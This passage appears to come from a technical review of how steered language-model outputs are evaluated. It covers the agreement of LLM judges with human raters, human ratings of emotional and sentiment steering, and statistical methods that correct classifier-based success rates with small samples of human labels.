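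A judge's prompt contains a text, a question about it and the permitted answers. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, to rate coherence from 1 (gibberish) to 5 and valence, or emotional tone, from −3 to 3. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) sorted answers into normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. Other judges compare two texts and pick the better one.

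Superficial features can sway these judgements. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines scoring bias as a systematic difference between a judge's scores for two inputs that differ only in such features. The researchers added an academic-style citation to answers, for example, or changed their tone, while keeping the facts and logic the same. They found that the bias lies largely along one direction in the judge's activations. Sensitivity to tone is a particular problem in steering studies, because steering is often meant to change the tone.

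*MetaSteer* (2026) raises another concern, that steering studies often use the same model to generate and evaluate texts. In its own check of 50 texts, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was about 0.70 between GPT-4o mini and a human annotator. The check used only one annotator, so it can't show whether a second person would have given similar ratings.

The most widely used check comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Its judge, also GPT-4o mini, scores whether a text expresses the target concept, follows the instruction, and is fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses the same kind of judge and cites AxBench's test, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The raters' scores correlated at 0.57 with each other and at 0.58 with the judge's.

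This makes the judge about as good as one more human rater, which is a modest standard. If raters' errors are independent, a judge that always gave the average opinion of a large crowd would correlate with a single rater at √0.57, or about 0.75. Under the same assumption, the actual judge would correlate with the crowd's average opinion at about 0.58/0.75, or 0.77.

Agreement also varies with what the judge is asked to rate. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of 100 steered texts from diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The judge matched the consensus of two annotators on 99 percent of texts for sentiment, 97 percent for topic, 89 percent for formality and 73 percent for fluency. On texts that the judge or the annotators labelled informal, agreement was only 55 percent. The annotators could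 see the judge's answer and only marked whether they agreed, which probably made them more likely to accept it. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis*, the judge's labels matched those of one annotator, who followed the same instructions, 94 percent of the time.

Informality was also difficult to judge in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), where 30 people gave 1,200 ratings to requests from a model steered to write more like a human user. The average of six people's ratings correlated with the language-model judge's ratings at 0.80 for brevity but only 0.44 for informality. People also agreed with each other least on informality, so there may have been no clear consensus for the judge to match.

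Language models can exaggerate the differences between methods even when they correctly judge which method is better. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, GPT-4o and human raters broadly agreed when comparing emotional texts, but the humans' comparisons showed smaller margins between methods. The raters were the study's own authors, so they may have expected a particular method to do better.

### 190 people rate emotional steering

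Diallo and colleagues ran a much larger human study and collected more than 7,000 ratings. They steered a Llama 3 model towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, using vectors at every layer and strengths from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They stopped at 0.35 because stronger steering had often produced incoherent text in early trials. The 19 prompts included "Compare the quality of coffee and tea" and "Write a letter to your parents".

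Each of the 190 participants rated 42 steered texts and six copies of the unsteered text, all for one prompt. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for comprehensibility and for each of the six emotions, judging the emotion the text conveyed rather than what they felt while reading it. Participants first had to pass a test of recognising emotions in text.

The table gives the average intensity of the target emotion, followed by average comprehensibility:

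| Target | Strength 0 | Strength 0.15 | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 / 5.91 | 1.63 / 5.66 | 2.95 / 5.16 | 3.10 / 4.10 |
| Disgust | 0.75 / 5.83 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.86 / 2.77 |
| Fear | 0.85 / 5.79 | 2.17 / 5.69 | 4.03 / 5.22 | 4.80 / 4.11 |

At a strength of 0.30, joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63, and sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.68. Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, so steering towards it failed.

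Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which raises emotion with little loss of comprehensibility. This choice is cautious, because at 0.15 the disgust and fear ratings had risen by only about a third of their total increase. Raising the strength to 0.25 nearly doubled the fear rating and lowered comprehensibility by about half a point, a trade-off some users would accept. For disgust, the same step lowered comprehensibility by a full point. Diallo and colleagues also say that each emotion needs its own setting.

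### What the correlation of 0.776 measures

The abstract reports a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and model "quality ratings", with a range of 0.157 to 0.985. The *IEEE Access* version, dated 3 November 2025, gives the same figures. But in the body of the paper, these are correlations between people's ratings of the target emotion's intensity and an emotion classifier's ratings of it. A prompted language model rated comprehensibility separately. The paper reports no correlation for comprehensibility, only that the human and model curves start to fall at about the same steering strength.

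Each correlation compares just eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. Because both sets of averages mostly rise with strength, almost anything else that rises with strength would correlate with them too. The steering strength itself is a useful comparison, since it contains no information about what the text says. The last column is calculated from the published human averages:

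| Target | Classifier's correlation with people | Strength's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Fear | 0.973 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| Joy | 0.813 | 0.80 |
| Anger | 0.758 | 0.96 |

Using the steering strength itself as each text's score would give an average correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on these five emotions, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. The high correlations therefore confirm that stronger steering raised both human and automatic scores, but they don't show that the classifier could identify which of two texts at the same strength sounded more frightened.

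The lowest correlation, 0.157, was for surprise. People's surprise ratings hardly changed with steering strength, so a low correlation was likely whether or not the classifier was accurate. Human raters also agreed poorly on surprise. The reliability of a ten-person average was 0.28, which the study's headline range of 0.71 to 0.87 leaves out.

The mean of 0.776 therefore describes none of the emotions well. It rises to 0.90 without surprise, and it would have been much lower for the same classifier if two emotions had failed instead of one. The figures for individual emotions are also imprecise, because each is based on only eight points. A standard 95 percent interval for anger runs from about 0.1 to 0.95, even if the eight averages are treated as independent.

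People and the classifier differed on anger. As steering towards anger grew stronger, the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. People found the texts angrier, but also more disgusted and sadder. In one text steered towards anger, children in the 1980s "are forced to wear the same clothes every day" because their parents are poor, which could sound angry or sad. People could rate a text highly for both anger and disgust, but emotion classifiers usually divide a total probability of one among the emotions, so a higher score for disgust leaves less for anger.

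The classifier also gave near-maximum scores for disgust at a strength of 0.35, where comprehensibility had fallen to 2.77. Choosing the strength by the classifier's score alone would have meant using the setting that readers found hardest to understand.

### Sentiment and toxicity in steered summaries

Unlike emotional stories, summaries must match a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, and most tests used 250 source documents. Braun and colleagues also compared steering to prompting for the same property.

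They measured sentiment from −1 to 1 with a rule-based word list and a classifier, and toxicity from 0 to 1 with two classifiers. These are the averages for news summaries by the smallest Llama model:

| | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt for less | Neutral prompt | Prompt for more | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
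| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering at a strength of 1 changed sentiment about as much as a prompt did, and a strength of 2 changed it much more. Steering had less of an advantage in larger models because they followed prompts better. With a prompt, less steering was needed. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt and a strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5, and reaching that level without the prompt took a strength of about 1.5.

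The toxicity results don't measure detoxification, because the unsteered summaries already scored 0.00 and left nothing to reduce. Steering towards toxicity raised the score only when the text was already breaking down, often into repetitions of a single swear word. At a strength of 2, the two classifiers gave average toxicity scores of 0.27 and 0.04. Braun and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to toxicity steering to safety training.

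Braun and colleagues checked their quality measures by having GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 250 summaries steered for readability. On scales from 0 to 1, average fluency fell from 0.98 without steering to 0.93 at a steering strength of 1, 0.69 at 1.5 and 0.45 at 2. Faithfulness to the source fell from 0.93 without steering to 0.69 at a strength of 2. Quality fell somewhat less under sentiment steering and collapsed at lower strengths under toxicity steering.

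The judge's fluency scores correlate at 0.99 with distinct-2 across the eleven strengths tested, so counting repeated word pairs would have shown the same decline. As in the emotion study, the correlation uses averages at each strength, so it doesn't show whether the two measures agree on individual summaries. People didn't rate fluency, so the check only compares two automatic measures.

People counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries per setting. For the smallest Llama model, they found 4 without steering, 10 at a sentiment strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. With samples this small, the differences could be due to chance. If steering had no effect and each contradiction was in a different summary, a difference at least as large as that between 4 and 10, in either direction, would occur about 11 percent of the time.

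Such errors can raise sentiment scores. The unsteered summary of one news story reports criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights across Ukraine. The positively steered version begins by saying that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A sentiment classifier would count this as a success because its only input is the summary.

### Steering only some of the tokens

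Braun and colleagues also tried switching steering off whenever the model's activation already lay beyond the average for the target property. This reduced the damage to the text but weakened the effect. Eshraghi and colleagues develop the idea by giving each method a budget, the share of tokens it may steer. The formula becomes

$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and $m_t$ is 1 for a steered token and 0 for the rest. The simpler of their two methods, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations point least in the desired direction. The other, CLABS, also keeps track of recent tokens. It steers a token with probability

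$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t$$

limited to between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is the current token's shortfall from the target, $\bar{e}_t$ is a moving average over roughly the last five tokens, and $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$ are weights. The researchers adjust $p_0$ to meet the budget. If the text has been off target for several tokens, the probability goes up, and a single stray word has less effect.

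Classifiers measured whether the text moved towards the target. On the emotion targets, CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect while steering about half the tokens. However, Eshraghi and colleagues had also used the emotion classifier to select the texts they built the vectors from, so it was not an independent judge. Some of the text steered towards fear may also not express it. After the prompt "Let's be friends!!", both methods produced continuations that open with "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'". A classifier may respond to the word "fear" even though a reader might find the sentence calm.

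Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether steering made the model less useful by generating answers to 200 ordinary instructions, with three random seeds. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each steered answer with an unsteered one, in random order, and a tie counted as half a win. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, whose unsteered answers have a perplexity of 23.0 and a distinct-2 of 0.91.

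| Steering | Wins, GPT-5 mini (%) | Wins, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity, every token | 43.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 0.68 |
| Less toxicity, half at random | 50.1 | 52.3 | 30.2 | 0.81 |
| Less toxicity, half by CLABS | 56.2 | 55.6 | 23.9 | 0.90 |
| Fear, every token | 38.4 | 39.6 | 48.6 | 0.62 |
| Fear, half at random | 40.7 | 44.7 | 33.1 | 0.78 |
| Fear, half by CLABS | 44.6 | 46.2 | 25.4 | 0.87 |

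Steering every token towards fear more than doubled perplexity, and the judges preferred the steered answer in fewer than 40 percent of comparisons. Distinct-2 also fell sharply, which matters because perplexity alone would be weak evidence of damage. Steering half the tokens with CLABS avoided most of the damage.

The 56 percent for toxicity reduction is harder to explain. Ordinary instructions are unlikely to elicit toxic text, so it is unclear why steering away from toxicity should improve the answers. The result is roughly two to three standard errors above 50 percent, depending on how independent the three seeds are. Steering may have made the answers more helpful, or it may have changed some superficial feature that both judges favour.

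### Two agreeing judges and no human raters

The two judges' win rates correlate at 0.91 across the 20 settings that Eshraghi and colleagues tested for toxicity reduction in Gemma 2 2B. The judge models come from different companies, so a quirk of one is less likely to have produced the result. But both read the same answers under the same instructions, so an unlucky sample or a badly worded prompt would affect both.

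Eshraghi and colleagues instructed the judges not to reward or penalise "tone, safety, or style differences" unless they made an answer less helpful or harder to understand. This keeps the usefulness score separate from the steering goal, but it means that neither judge assessed whether the text was less toxic. A person who asked for a recipe and got a frightened reply would probably mind the tone, so human win rates for fear steering could be lower than 38 percent. They could also be closer to 50 percent, since human raters in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* saw smaller differences than GPT-4o did. Eshraghi and colleagues had no human raters and acknowledge that their procedure does not remove all evaluator bias.

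The judges also disagree on some close comparisons. When methods could steer only a fifth of the tokens, GPT-5 mini gave a win rate of 58.6 percent to a rival method that steers where the model is uncertain, and 53.0 percent to CFP. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 56.7 and 56.4 percent, so a paper that used only Claude would have reported a tie instead of a clear lead for the rival.

Agreement between two judges is enough to detect a collapse in quality, especially when repetition also rises. People in the emotion study also found strongly steered text harder to understand. Agreement is much weaker evidence for small differences, or for whether a text expresses fear. A human study could settle the large differences with 200 independent comparisons, which would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to distinguish 38 percent from 50. When CFP and CLABS steer half the tokens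 towards lower toxicity, their GPT-5 mini scores are less than a point apart. Detecting a difference that small would take almost 50,000 human comparisons for each method.

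## Correcting classifier counts with a small set of human labels

A classifier can label every text that a steered model writes, but its errors bias the measured success rate, and labeling more texts does not reduce that bias. Human labels are the standard, but 100 of them leave an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way when the true success rate is 80 percent. Several methods combine the two. The classifier labels all the steered texts, people label a small random sample of them, and the texts with both labels show how often the classifier errs and in which direction.

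### The bias of classify and count

Classify and count means reporting the share of texts that a classifier labels as successes. Let $p$ be the true success rate, as people would judge it. The classifier passes a share tpr (the true positive rate) of the real successes and a share fpr (the false positive rate) of the real failures. The measured rate $m$ is therefore

$$m = \mathrm{tpr}\cdot p + \mathrm{fpr}\cdot(1-p)$$

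A classifier with a true positive rate (tpr) of 90 percent and a false positive rate (fpr) of 10 percent gives a score of 34 percent to a system that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 82 percent to one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. It overstates the success of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by tpr − fpr, so a ten-point lead is measured as eight points.

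Solving the equation for $p$ gives the corrected rate:

$$p = \frac{m-\mathrm{fpr}}{\mathrm{tpr}-\mathrm{fpr}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the classifier must do better than guessing, because tpr must exceed fpr. If the two are close, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error in the estimates. On strongly detoxified text, where hardly anything is toxic, the measured rate can fall below the estimated fpr, which makes the corrected rate negative.

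The error rates must come from the steered text. A classifier's accuracy on film reviews is a poor guide to its accuracy on stories, and steering can change the error rates too. In the earlier example of two equally good systems, one was trained on the classifier's scores. Correcting its count with the other system's error rates would give 81 percent, further from the true 60 percent than the uncorrected 71 percent.

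### 30,000 sentiment stories

*Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction of this kind on short stories. Three chatbots each wrote 10,000 stories, given a title and a requested sentiment (positive, neutral or negative). Two researchers labelled 100 stories per chatbot, agreeing on 257 of the 300 and settling the rest by discussion. Three classifiers labelled every story: a small sentiment model distilled from BERT, Llama 3.2 3B with a written prompt, and GPT-5. A story counts as a success if its label matches the requested sentiment.

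| Chatbot | People (%) | Small classifier (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87 | 60.9 | 72.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 59.9 | 70.5 | 74.6 |

All three classifiers give every chatbot too low a score. For Llama-2-7B, GPT-5 passed 70 of the 80 stories that people had called successes and one of the 18 that they had called failures. Its tpr is thus 87.5 percent and its fpr 5.6 percent, and the corrected rate is

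$$\frac{0.743-0.056}{0.875-0.056} \approx 0.84$$

These counts add up to 98 stories, not 100, and Saaro and colleagues do not explain the missing two. Their later results fit a human success rate of 80 out of 98, or 81.6 percent.

With only 18 failures, the fpr is very uncertain. One false positive in 18 is compatible with any true rate from almost zero to 27 percent, and over that range the corrected rate runs from 85 down to 78 percent. The tpr rests on more stories but matters more here, because most of the stories are successes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of error in one formula. For $n$ classifier labels, $n_s$ human-labelled successes and $n_f$ human-labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

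$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{fpr}(1-\mathrm{fpr})}{n_f} + p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{tpr}(1-\mathrm{tpr})}{n_s}}{(\mathrm{tpr}-\mathrm{fpr})^2}$$

Their 95 percent interval for Llama-2-7B, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from about 76 to 93 percent. The 98 human labels alone give a slightly narrower interval, about 73 to 88 percent. GPT-5's thousands of labels add no precision here because the inversion uses the human labels only to estimate the error rates, and not as direct evidence of the success rate.

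### Bayesian classify and count

Saaro and colleagues use both kinds of information. Their model treats $p$, tpr and fpr as three unknowns and works out which combinations fit all the labels:

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(s_h+1,\; B-s_h+1)$$

$$\mathrm{tpr} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(tp+1,\; fn+1)$$

$$\mathrm{fpr} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(fp+1,\; tn+1)$$

$$s_m \sim \mathrm{Binomial}\big(N-B,\; \mathrm{tpr}\cdot p+\mathrm{fpr}\,(1-p)\big)$$

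$$P(p,\mathrm{tpr},\mathrm{fpr}\mid \text{labels}) \propto P(p)\,P(\mathrm{tpr})\,P(\mathrm{fpr})\,P(s_m\mid p,\mathrm{tpr},\mathrm{fpr})$$

The first line describes what the human labels alone imply about the success rate. $B$ is the number of human-labelled stories, and $s_h$ is the number of successes among them. A Beta distribution is a curve over values from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as labels accumulate. For 80 successes and 18 failures, the curve is Beta(81, 19), which has a mean of 81 percent and a standard deviation of about four points.

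The second line does the same for the tpr, using the successes that the classifier passed ($tp$) and missed ($fn$). With 70 and 10, the mean is 87 percent. The third line covers the fpr, using the failures that the classifier wrongly passed ($fp$) and correctly rejected ($tn$). With 1 and 17, the mean is 10 percent, and the standard deviation is more than six points because there are so few failures.

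The fourth line adds the stories that only the classifier labelled. $N$ is the total number of stories, and $s_m$ is the number the classifier passed among the remaining $N-B$. The probability in the brackets is the classify-and-count formula. The three means above imply that GPT-5 would pass about 72 percent of the stories, but it passed 74.3 percent, and with about 9,900 labels a two-point gap is far too large to be chance. At least one of the means must be somewhat off. For example, a success rate of 82 percent with a tpr of 88 percent and an fpr of 12 percent would give 74.3 percent.

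The last line multiplies the four parts, so a combination scores well only if it fits both the human labels and the classifier's total. A program draws tens of thousands of combinations in proportion to this product. The result is the spread of $p$ among them. For Llama-2-7B, the published statistics imply a corrected rate of 82 to 84 percent with each of the three classifiers. Plain inversion gives 92 percent with the small classifier and 82 percent with Llama 3.2 3B.

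### The false certainty it removes

A classifier labels so many texts that its raw success rate has a tiny margin of error, but that margin is centered on the wrong value. Using human labels alone, Saaro and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.85 that Llama-3.3-70B has a higher success rate than Llama-2-7B.

| Classifier | Probability from raw counts | Probability after correction |
|---|---|---|
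| Small classifier | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The small classifier's raw counts put Llama-2-7B ahead by 2.6 points, nearly four standard errors, so a paper that relied on them would have reported the wrong winner with near certainty. GPT-5 made a similar but weaker mistake on the other close pair, scoring Mistral-7B 0.3 points above Llama-2-7B when people had Llama-2-7B ahead. The correction raised the probability that Llama-2-7B is better from 0.33 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 from human labels.

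The experiment can't show that the corrected rates are closer to the truth than the human rates. Saaro and colleagues measure success by how closely the corrected rates match the human labels, but the correction used those same labels, so some agreement is built in. A proper test would need several hundred more human labels that were not used in the correction. They also conclude that a classifier needs separate calibration for each chatbot, which is a sensible precaution, although GPT-5's true positive rate ranged only from 86 to 88 percent across chatbots, a difference well within chance.

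### How much a classifier label is worth

Saaro and colleagues measured the gain from classifier labels as the number of extra human labels that would have given the same certainty. About 9,900 GPT-5 labels were equivalent to at most 104 human labels, and the small classifier's labels were equivalent to between 28 and 59. The classifier labels add so little because the classifiers' error rates were estimated from only about 100 stories. In simulations with 500 human labels, GPT-5's labels were equivalent to about 480 more, so in both cases adding them was roughly equivalent to doubling the human sample.

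Classifier labels can make an estimate less certain when successes are rare. In a parallel test with images, one generator drew the right number of animals in only 5 of 100 pictures, and one detector recognised none of the five. Adding that detector's labels made the estimate less certain, so they had a value of −33. Correcting a toxicity score after strong detoxification could run into the same shortage, with only a handful of toxic texts for estimating the tpr.

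Saaro and colleagues describe their datasets as toy tasks and their classifiers as weak. They also note that the model uses one success rate for all three sentiments, although the chatbots were less successful at writing neutral stories. The chatbots followed written instructions and had not been trained on a classifier's scores, so the experiment doesn't test the correction when steering has exploited the classifier's errors.

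### Control variates and prediction-powered inference

Another approach starts from the human average and uses the classifier to adjust for an unlucky sample. GPT-5 passed 72.4 percent of the 98 human-labelled Llama-2-7B stories but 74.3 percent of all 10,000. The labelled sample was therefore slightly worse than the whole, and the human success rate should go up a little. If $\bar{y}$ is the human success rate in the sample and $m_B$ the classifier's rate on the same texts, then

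$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m - m_B)$$

Statisticians call the classifier's score a control variate. The formula ignores the classifier at $\lambda = 0$ and becomes the basic form of prediction-powered inference at $\lambda = 1$. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form, which needs no assumptions about how the classifier works. A poor classifier can make it less precise than human labels alone, so Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose $\lambda$ from the data. Here the best value is about 0.6. All of these versions are unbiased only if the human-labeled texts are a random sample of the texts in question.

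| Method for Llama-2-7B with GPT-5 | Success rate (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 81.6 | 3.9 |
| Inverted error rates | 83.9 | 4.0 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 83.5 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned $\lambda$ | 82.8 | 2.8 |
| Bayesian classify and count | about 83 | 2.8 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with yes/no labels and large samples, the tuned version is as precise as fitting all three unknowns by maximum likelihood, and that no standard estimator is more precise. The Bayesian model fits the same three unknowns, which is why the last two rows agree. They also prove that inversion is less precise than even the untuned version unless the classifier is perfect. On human votes between pairs of chatbots, with about 40 to 50 votes for calibration, their 90 percent intervals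 were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version and 76 to 96 points wide with inversion, which is too wide to be useful.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer inversion because it still works when the labelled sample and the texts under evaluation have different success rates, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. A researcher could therefore reuse old labels. Assuming equal error rates is risky for steering, however, because a change in steering strength can alter them as well as the success rate, and fresh labels avoid this problem.

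How much any of these methods can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the classifier's score and the average human judgement of each text. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, show that the control variate reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the variance from raters' disagreement divided by the variance in quality between texts. With no disagreement, halving the labels takes a correlation of 0.71. GPT-5's correlation with the settled labels on the Llama-2-7B stories happens to be 0.71, which is why it roughly doubled the sample.

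Noisier human raters reduce the share of labels that an automatic metric can save. For the fluency of news summaries, Chaganty and colleagues measured a $\gamma$ of 1.23, so even a perfect metric would save at most 45 percent of the labels. With the metrics of 2018, they saved 7 to 13 percent on summaries and question answering. Automatic judges have improved a great deal since then, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

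### When only the ranking matters

Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, argue that a classifier used to choose between systems only has to rank them in the same order as people do, so it may not need to give correct success rates. They trained classifiers to detect four strategies in counterspeech (replies that challenge online hate) and the reply's stance towards the hateful author. Six language models wrote replies to 1,000 hateful comments. For each attribute, two experts labelled 100 replies per model.

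Zheng and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models make 15 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.87 means that the classifier ordered 14 of them correctly.

| Attribute | Classifier's macro-F1 | Agreement with experts' ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|---|
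| Denouncing hate | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Factual correction | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Empathy | 0.81 | not significant |
| Stance | 0.75 | not significant |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 0.64 | 0.87 |

(Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over an attribute's possible labels.)

The hypocrisy classifier was the least accurate but ranked the models almost perfectly, while the empathy classifier did well on individual replies but failed the ranking test. This can happen because, under the bias formula, errors that are equally common for every system shrink the gaps between systems but keep their order, whereas errors that affect one system more than another can reverse it.

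The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With six models and no ties, an exact test gives a significant result only if at most one of the 15 pairs is in the wrong order. When the classifiers for empathy and stance failed, Zheng and colleagues replaced each with a version that was trained on a single annotator's labels and had passed the same test. But there were five single-annotator versions for each attribute, so one could pass by luck. The team then used the classifiers to rank 15 language models, most of which had not been in the test. In the story experiment, GPT-5 ordered two of the three pairs correctly but got the closest one wrong, so a judge that ranks some systems correctly may still misplace a new one.

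They also tested how many expert labels the check needs by drawing samples of 10 to 90 from the 100 labels for each model. The results stabilized at 75 to 90 labels. Some of this stability is expected, because a sample of 90 out of 100 can hardly differ from the full set.

### Splitting a labelling budget between systems

Suppose researchers can afford $n$ human labels to compare two systems. The variance of the estimated difference is

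$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)(1-\rho_i^2)$ is the variance per label that remains after the classifier has helped, with $\rho_i$ now the correlation with the human labels themselves. The best split gives each system labels in proportion to $\sigma_i$. This is Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling that *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends to cases where the variances are unknown at the start.

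With GPT-5 as the classifier, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.27 for Llama-2-7B, so 200 labels would be split 96 to 104, and an even split is just as good in practice. The split matters more when the systems differ a lot. If one succeeds 95 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the classifier is equally helpful for both, the weaker system should get about 70 percent of the labels. Detecting a five-point difference between two systems like these Llama models with 80 percent probability would take about 860 labels in total with GPT-5 and 1,640 without it.

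Steering papers usually compare one new method with several older ones. The new method should get more labels than each older method because its error enters every comparison. With $k$ older methods of similar variance, the best ratio of labels is $\sqrt{k}$ to 1. With four older methods and 600 labels, the new method gets 200 and each older method gets 100.

Researchers can also choose which of a system's texts to label. People agreed with GPT-5 on 70 of the 71 Llama-2-7B stories it passed, but they also counted 10 of the 27 it rejected as successes. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in the rejected stories, which are a quarter of the total. Neyman's rule would give these stories nearly 60 percent of the labels, which would cut the standard error from 2.8 to about 2.2 points. Shifting fewer labels would be safer, because the agreement rate of 70 out of 71 is itself an estimate.

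When people label some groups of texts at a higher rate than others, the labels must be weighted to compensate. If they label half of the rejected texts and a twentieth of the accepted ones, each label from the rejected group must count 2 times and each from the accepted group 20 times. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that without such a correction, the result can stay biased however many labels people add. It also proves that no number of scores from an automatic judge can alone guarantee finding the best of several systems. Its method uses the automatic judge widely, collects human labels mainly where they could change which system ranks first, and stops once the leader is clear.

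Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if researchers keep checking the results and stop once they like them. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. In simulations, this held even when the LLM judges were biased or shared most of their errors, because validity depends on randomly selecting the texts that people label, not on the judges' accuracy. A research group could therefore start with 50 labels per system, drop the systems that are clearly behind, and use the rest of the labeling budget on those that are still close.
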